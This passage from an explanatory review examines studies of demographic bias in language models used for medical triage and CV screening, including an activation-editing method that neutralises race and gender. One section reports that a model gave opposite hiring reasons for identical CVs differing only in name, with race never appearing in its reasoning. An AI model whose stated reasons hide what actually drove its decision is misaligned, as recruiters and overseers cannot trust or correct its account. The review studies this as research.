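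The physicians' gain of 0.8 points is weak evidence of how stable they are. The researchers kept a case only if at least two of the three physicians who read the edited version gave the original answer, which removed most of the evidence of physicians changing their minds. The models' losses are more informative because the selection did not depend on the models' answers.

Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged decision also doesn't prove the two versions are medically equivalent. A physician might find the hesitant version less urgent and still want to see the patient. Asking for more detail, such as how soon the patient should come in, might reveal that difference.

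It would have helped to have a second group of physicians read the original versions, to show how often the majority changes without any edit. Neutral rewrites of similar length, like the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used, would show whether the models react to tone or to any rewording. It is also unclear how closely GPT-4o's edits, such as the odd "My arms really sometimes hurt", resemble the way anxious patients write. All five models are well behind today's best, so the sizes of the losses may not apply to current systems.

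A loss of accuracy after a gender swap doesn't show that a model treats women worse than men, either. In the original texts, MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate on women's visits than on men's, which the paper calls a female disadvantage. But the gap between the same two groups was still 5.5 points after the swap, when the texts presented the women as men. If the stated gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it. The two groups' cases probably differed in difficulty.

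### Medical students and machine-written summaries

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had made a similar comparison in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, with 800 texts, 36 medical students and four older models, including GPT-4. They asked the same three questions but did not define correct answers. They concluded that gender and style edits affected the models more than the students.

The measure behind that conclusion, mutual information, has a serious weakness. It measures how much a reader's answer to the original reveals about the answer to the edited version. A model that always answers "no" is perfectly consistent but scores zero, because its first answer tells a tester nothing new. The models came close to this, almost never recommending managing at home and almost always recommending tests or other resources. Some of their apparent instability may therefore come from giving the same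 answer nearly every time. The later study's accuracy scores avoid this problem.

The students also agreed only weakly with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The physicians in the later study agreed far more closely (about 0.80 to 0.87).

The earlier study's most useful finding came from changing the format of the patient's description. One AI system played a doctor and questioned another that played the patient, and GPT-4 then summarised the patient's replies. When given these summaries instead of the original description, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or other resources about 20% less often. The models' recommendations changed much less. The students may have been right to change theirs, because a summary leaves out anything the simulated doctor did not ask about, and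 keeping the same recommendation can be a mistake when important information is missing.

### When gender is medical evidence

Sometimes a patient's sex does change the likely diagnosis. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea to three newer models, changing only the patient's age and gender. The table shows how often each model sent a 25-year-old to the emergency room, out of 30 runs.

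| Model | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% |

There was no difference for 65-year-olds. Wong proposes an explanation based on idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull without a known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women and mostly affects those of childbearing age. The models tended to give young women this diagnosis and recommend an ordinary appointment, while for men they more often suggested a possible tumour. Claude's answers fit only part of this account. It mentioned the condition for every 25-year-old of either sex, but its answers for men differed in also listing a possible tumour in 96.7% of runs.

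Wong argues that the models should send men and women to hospital equally often, because the condition can cause permanent blindness and both possible causes need urgent examination. This is medically plausible, but no physicians read the description, so the test can't show which rate is right. The models also advised going promptly for many of the appointments they recommended to women. The test used only one description, so the size of the gap doesn't indicate how often such gaps occur.

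The example does show a limit of keyword filtering. The description contains none of the words that *Sense and Sensitivity* used to exclude cases from its gender edits, so the filter would have let a case like this through. A tester needs a physician to judge whether the patient's sex matters.

### Hiring with and without a company's careers page

An invariance test is easier to justify in hiring, because employers should not treat race or gender as evidence at all. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models up to 120 real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each person. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Marks works at Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those tested.

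Every prompt also contained one of four instructions to be fair, such as a short reminder that discrimination is illegal or a ban on discriminating either for or against historically disadvantaged groups. In this simple setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed average racial gaps of about one point. The instructions worked less well for gender with GPT-4o, which already favoured women by almost four points.

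Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the average racial gap rose to 6.6 points for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Gemini and 8.9 for Claude. The open model Mistral Small 24B had the largest average gap, 11.6 points, and its gap reached 14.9 with one instruction. In all these cases, the models favoured Black applicants over White ones. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women.

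The praise for a broad range of perspectives in Meta's text does not seem to explain the direction of the gaps. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity, and text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking the models to give brief reasons before deciding reduced the gaps, though GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by almost four points. When the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the gaps widened again. In a separate test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the name and pronouns were different, and race and gender never appeared in its reasoning. For one CV, it called a military background transferable when the applicant was "Tamika Williams" but gave it as a reason for rejection when the applicant was "Todd Baker", and a recruiter who read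 only one of these explanations would have found nothing suspicious.

### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop four open models from using race and gender at all. Their method, affine concept editing, assumes that each attribute corresponds to a direction in the activations, much as tense does. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on short machine-written scenarios that differ only in the person's race, and average the activations for each group at every layer. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
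2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find the neutral point *b*, halfway between the two groups along that direction:

   *b* = ½(*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*)

4. While the model reads a CV, move its activations *v* to the neutral point along *u*, at every token and every layer:

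   *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

The method repeats the same steps for gender. For example, suppose a layer had only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 6. If *v* = (5, 5), its position along *u* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is 1 more than *b*. The method subtracts 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (4.4, 4.2), whose position is 6. The activations stay the same in every direction at right angles to *u*, so most other information should survive.

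Setting the position along *u* to zero is simpler and worked for two of the models in early trials, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value these models normally produce, whereas the neutral point lies between two values they do produce.

The next table shows the results with Meta's text. The gaps are in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, ignoring their direction. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

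| Model | Race gap, before and after | Gender gap, before and after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → 1.9 | 6.8 → 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → 0.5 | 0.6 → 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 1.6 | 2.6 → 2.3 | −3.7 |

The edit greatly reduced the racial gaps. Each acceptance rate comes from about 222 decisions, so a remaining gap of one or two points amounts to a few decisions and could be chance. The results for gender are weaker, and Gemma 3 12B barely improved. After the edit, it favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 with another. The paper reports that all gaps fell below 2.5%, but it averages the signed gaps across the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

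A further experiment suggests that the race direction captures more than names. The researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B both favoured applicants from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly White ones by 7.6 points. The edit changed this gap to about one point the other way for Mistral and about two for Gemma. A direction learned from scenarios about race would be unlikely to remove a preference unrelated to race, such as one based only on the colleges' prestige.

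Closing a gap can also change how strict a model is. Before the edit, Gemma 3 12B accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. Afterwards it accepted 67% of both, so it had become more lenient towards everyone. Correcting bias can't explain a rate above both of the original ones, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Mistral became stricter instead, accepting about a third of each group, close to its original rate for White applicants. An employer who used the edit would have to check how many people the model now accepts, as well as whether it treats groups equally.

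### Is the edit better than an instruction?

An instruction is very easy to add and can be used with any chat model, but its effect was hard to predict. With the instruction that forbade discrimination in both directions, Mistral had a racial gap of 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 points with the other three instructions. With the same instruction, Gemini had a gap of 10.8 points, twice its gap with the instruction that worked best for it. A developer who chose an instruction by testing one model could easily choose a poor one for another model.

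Adding the edit removed most of the racial gap that remained despite the instructions. Every realistic prompt contained an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the instructions helped or how well the edit would work alone. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so the model's developer could apply it, but a company that rents a commercial model can't.

No one seems to have directly replicated the edit yet. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt on two smaller models, which used distributed alignment search to find the activations that represent race. It roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt changed. *Fairness Pruning*, from July 2026, focuses on locating individual units that react to demographic details in models with up to three billion parameters, and leaves reducing the bias for later.

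### Hiring tests on newer models

A much larger test supports the direction of the gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious profiles for real job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The table shows the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points.

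| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 for White names | 1.9 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | none | 5.8 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 3.0 for Black names | for women |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.6 for Black names | for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | none | none |

Nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured Black names, and the other four showed no clear gap. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The contact rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with White names. Most of the newer models therefore had a smaller racial gap than human recruiters, and it was in the opposite direction.

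These results don't test the main finding about realistic context, because the prompts named the employer but did not describe its culture. GPT-5.4-mini might still show a gap if the prompts included that description. It also answered with its reasoning switched off.

A small net gap can again hide many individual changes. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision in 3,643 pairs (15%), although its gap was only three points. It may have changed some of these decisions because of the particular name rather than race. Comparing pairs of White names, or pairs of Black names, would show how many.

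Other hiring systems can favour different groups. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a widespread preference for women in tests of language models, but also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered wording of job advertisements in male-dominated fields. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit of software that ranks CVs by their embeddings found that it favoured White names in 85% of comparisons.

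Leaving the final decision to a person may not correct such preferences. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI whose recommendations favoured certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, people followed them up to 90% of the time.
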